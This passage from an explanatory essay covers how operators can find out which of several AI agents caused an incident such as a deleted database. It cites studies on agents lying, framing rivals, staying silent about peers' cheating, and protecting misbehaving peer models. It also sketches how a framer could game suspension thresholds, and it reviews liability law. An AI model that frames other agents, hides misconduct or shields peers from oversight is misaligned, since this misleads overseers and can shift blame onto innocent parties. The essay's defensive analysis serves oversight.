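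Anthropic compared the listener with two simple rules, which were to believe every report or to ignore the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing routes with about 0.85 accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule.

These conditions made the listener's task fairly easy, because three of the four scouts were always honest and the liar lied repeatedly without adapting. An agent that wanted to frame B could tell the truth for months and lie only about the deletion, leaving no earlier contradictions to learn from. If no other agent saw what happened, there might be no contradiction at all.

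Making agents more suspicious wouldn't solve the problem, because they also ignore honest witnesses. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. So if C were the only agent that knew B was innocent, the group might still blame B after discussing it.

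Agents also differ in whether they report misconduct at all. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 420 teams of three agents coding tasks that they could not pass honestly. In a third of the teams, a scripted fourth member posted that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 told the user about the cheating in 87–97% of their final reports. The other five models did so in 0–20% of theirs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message. Telling agents that a human auditor reviewed the chat made little difference, with 31% reporting the cheating compared with 29% otherwise.

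An agent's silence about B is therefore weak evidence that B did nothing wrong, especially if the agent never saw what B did. Even the diligent Claude agents were repeating another agent's admission. If someone had posted that admission under a false name, the Claude agents would probably have passed on a false confession.

Real confessions have the same weakness. Mao and colleagues found that agents accepted false blame at rates ranging from 3.5% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 69% for the small model Qwen-3.5-9B.

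Agents report more reliably when they can inspect evidence themselves, at least in small teams. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), five leading models each worked with one teammate and had access to a log with deleted entries. They opened it and reported the deletion in all 180 runs. But Anthropic's Opus and Fable models wrongly reported that nothing was amiss more often with 16 teammates than with four or eight. Agents may also deliberately clear a guilty colleague. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model it tested sometimes misbehaved to protect another model.

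If an operator gives all this testimony to an AI auditor, the auditor can simply repeat it. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents each completed a step and filed a report. In 7,996 runs with no fault and no alarm, the auditor accused nobody. In fault-free runs where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party 34% or 63% of the time, depending on which model ran the six agents.

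Arslan traced much of the problem to one field in the reports, where agents named the step they suspected. In the chains that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, the agents' suggestions often didn't include the true source of the fault. In those cases, the auditor found the source 4.1% of the time from the reports, but 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Deleting the field raised the auditor's accuracy with the reports to 45.2%. But when the suggestions did include the true source, deleting the field lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

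Whether to delete the field therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong. Deleting it gains 41.2 percentage points when they are wrong and loses 14.7 when they are right, so it helps if they are wrong more than about 26% of the time (14.7 ÷ (41.2 + 14.7)). An operator can estimate that rate using test cases with known answers. When the agents were wrong, stronger auditors running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also did better without the field, by 8.5 to 39 points.

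The company could likewise ask A and C which files they opened and what they saw before asking whom they suspect. It should also record who made each accusation and how confidently. In the Werewolf tests by Yang and colleagues, a direct accusation from a werewolf moved suspicion more than twice as far as a tentative one, so an agent can do more damage by sounding certain.

### Before the culprit is known

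The company can contain the damage without identifying the culprit. It can disconnect all three agents from the production systems and backups, and replace the shared password in case an outsider has it. It should pause the agents instead of shutting them down, because a shutdown could destroy their working memory.

Next, the company should copy the server logs, shared files, edit history and each agent's transcript to storage that no agent can reach. It must do this before anyone repairs anything, including an agent trying to remove its own malicious code, as some did in Anthropic's turf war. It should also keep the exact model available for questioning and replays.

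It is usually better to suspend the same privileges for every suspect than to single out B. If A planted B's name, restricting all three agents keeps A from gaining an advantage over B. The drawback is that a single act can then disrupt three agents' work, which an attacker might want. The company can limit the disruption by letting the agents read files and propose changes while a person approves anything that would alter a live system.

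Restricting irreversible actions also limits the damage an accused agent can do to the company while trying to fix things. Mao and colleagues tested a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited new, checkable evidence or a user reconfirmed the action. With GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the share of runs in which a false accusation led to damage fell from about 42% to 12%.

The company can then look for evidence from an independent source, such as the database provider's own log, rather than more statements from agents that read the same false note. If the company uses AI analysts, it should give them the original records as well as the agents' accounts. A person should then check the passages used to support any accusation, since the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation made mistakes.

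### How sure should the operator be?

How much evidence the company needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose that wrongly suspending an innocent agent costs 1 unit and leaving a guilty one running costs 9. If p is the probability that the agent is guilty, suspending it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and leaving it running has an expected cost of p × 9. Suspension is cheaper when:

9p > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

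This threshold supports restricting all three agents at first, because each has a one in three chance of being guilty. If exactly one is guilty, suspending all three gives a loss of 2, one for each innocent agent. Suspending only B gives no loss if B is guilty, but a loss of 10 if it isn't, because an innocent agent stops and the culprit continues. With a 55% chance that B did it, the expected loss from suspending only B is 0.45 × 10, or 4.5. Suspending only B has the lower expected loss once that probability exceeds 80%. If the other two are equally suspect, each then falls below the 10% threshold.

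Different actions need different thresholds, as these illustrative costs show:

| Action | Cost if the agent is innocent | Cost of not acting if it is guilty | Act if the probability of guilt exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an ordinary agent | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Suspend a monitor | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Permanently delete an agent that is already suspended | 19 | 1 | 95% |

The threshold for deletion is high because deletion can't be undone and does little to prevent further harm once an agent is suspended. It could also destroy evidence that would clear the agent. The same reasoning applies to training on an incident, which is hard to reverse and rarely urgent.

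A framer can exploit the 10% threshold. Suppose the company ran 20 equally suspect agents, each with a 5% chance of being guilty. To get B suspended, A would only have to raise B's chance to 10%. A clue would do this if it seemed slightly more than twice as likely to appear with B guilty as with B innocent. A planted name could easily be enough. A could repeat this whenever B returned, and the harm from wrongly suspending B would grow each time while the culprit kept working. To get a monitor past its 40% threshold, A would need a clue about 13 times as likely under guilt as under innocence, which is harder to fake.

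When the threshold is close to zero, false reports can eliminate most of the population. This happened within three rounds in Ye and Steinhardt's fishing simulation when they told the bad agents to win aggressively.

The company could protect itself by allowing for the chance of framing when it calculates the probability of guilt. It could also let each suspension expire after a few hours unless somebody finds independent evidence. Another option is to make repeated false accusations less effective. The most consistent of Ye and Steinhardt's methods gives each agent a reputation:

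reputation = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

v is the number of an agent's reports that a checker has upheld, f is the number the checker has rejected, and k sets how heavily a false report counts. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. If k is 3, one false report lowers this to 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and a second lowers it to 2 ÷ 12, or 0.17. The system checks an accused agent only when its accusers' reputations add up to at least 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with two false reports would need three others with the same record.

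This method ranked first or second of five in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing any agent whose report the checker rejected worked better in several cases with blatant liars, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. Reputation gives little protection against an agent that reports honestly for a long time and then makes one false accusation. It also fails if a discredited agent can return under a new name.

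### What the law requires

The main record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act don't apply yet. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as many used in hiring or lending, to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the logging articles. Dumbris's *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved* (2026) pointed out in May that other EU rules kept their dates,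 including those on cybersecurity and the resilience of financial firms' computer systems.

Agents that write code and run servers may never count as high-risk. Even for systems that do, Article 12's general requirement doesn't mention agent instances. A log might therefore satisfy the law and still show only that a shared service account deleted the database.

A customer who sues the company over lost data may not need to know which agent did it. The company chose and ran all three agents and gave them access, so it may be liable whether B deleted the database or A framed B. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes a California law, AB 316, that took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company therefore couldn't defend itself by blaming an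 agent, though the customer would still have to prove the rest of the case.

Legal or technical attribution can therefore be settled without the other. A court could hold the company responsible while its engineers still didn't know which instance had acted. The engineers could also prove that A did it without settling who should pay, for example if another company had supplied A and given it a faulty tool.

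If different companies run the agents, the court does need to know which agent did what. In Srinivasan's example, one company's agent passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's agent. A court may treat several companies as jointly responsible for a harm, but it needs evidence of what each contributed. Without a record of the instructions and data at each handoff, the injured person may be unable to show which agent caused the harm, and the court can't divide the fault. Framing would make this worse, because an agent that planted a rival's name could make the rival's company pay.

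Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what it received and produced, and who developed it. Each agent would also need an identity that others could verify. Another proposal is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer can show otherwise. This would help people who can't identify the culprit and give the developer a reason to keep good records. But the developer could also be held responsible for another company's fault if the records were missing or false.

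*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no single logical end. It suggests blame could shift towards whoever ran the agents under negligent policies. Giving three agents one password and no separate logs might then count against the company, even if nobody learned which agent deleted the database.
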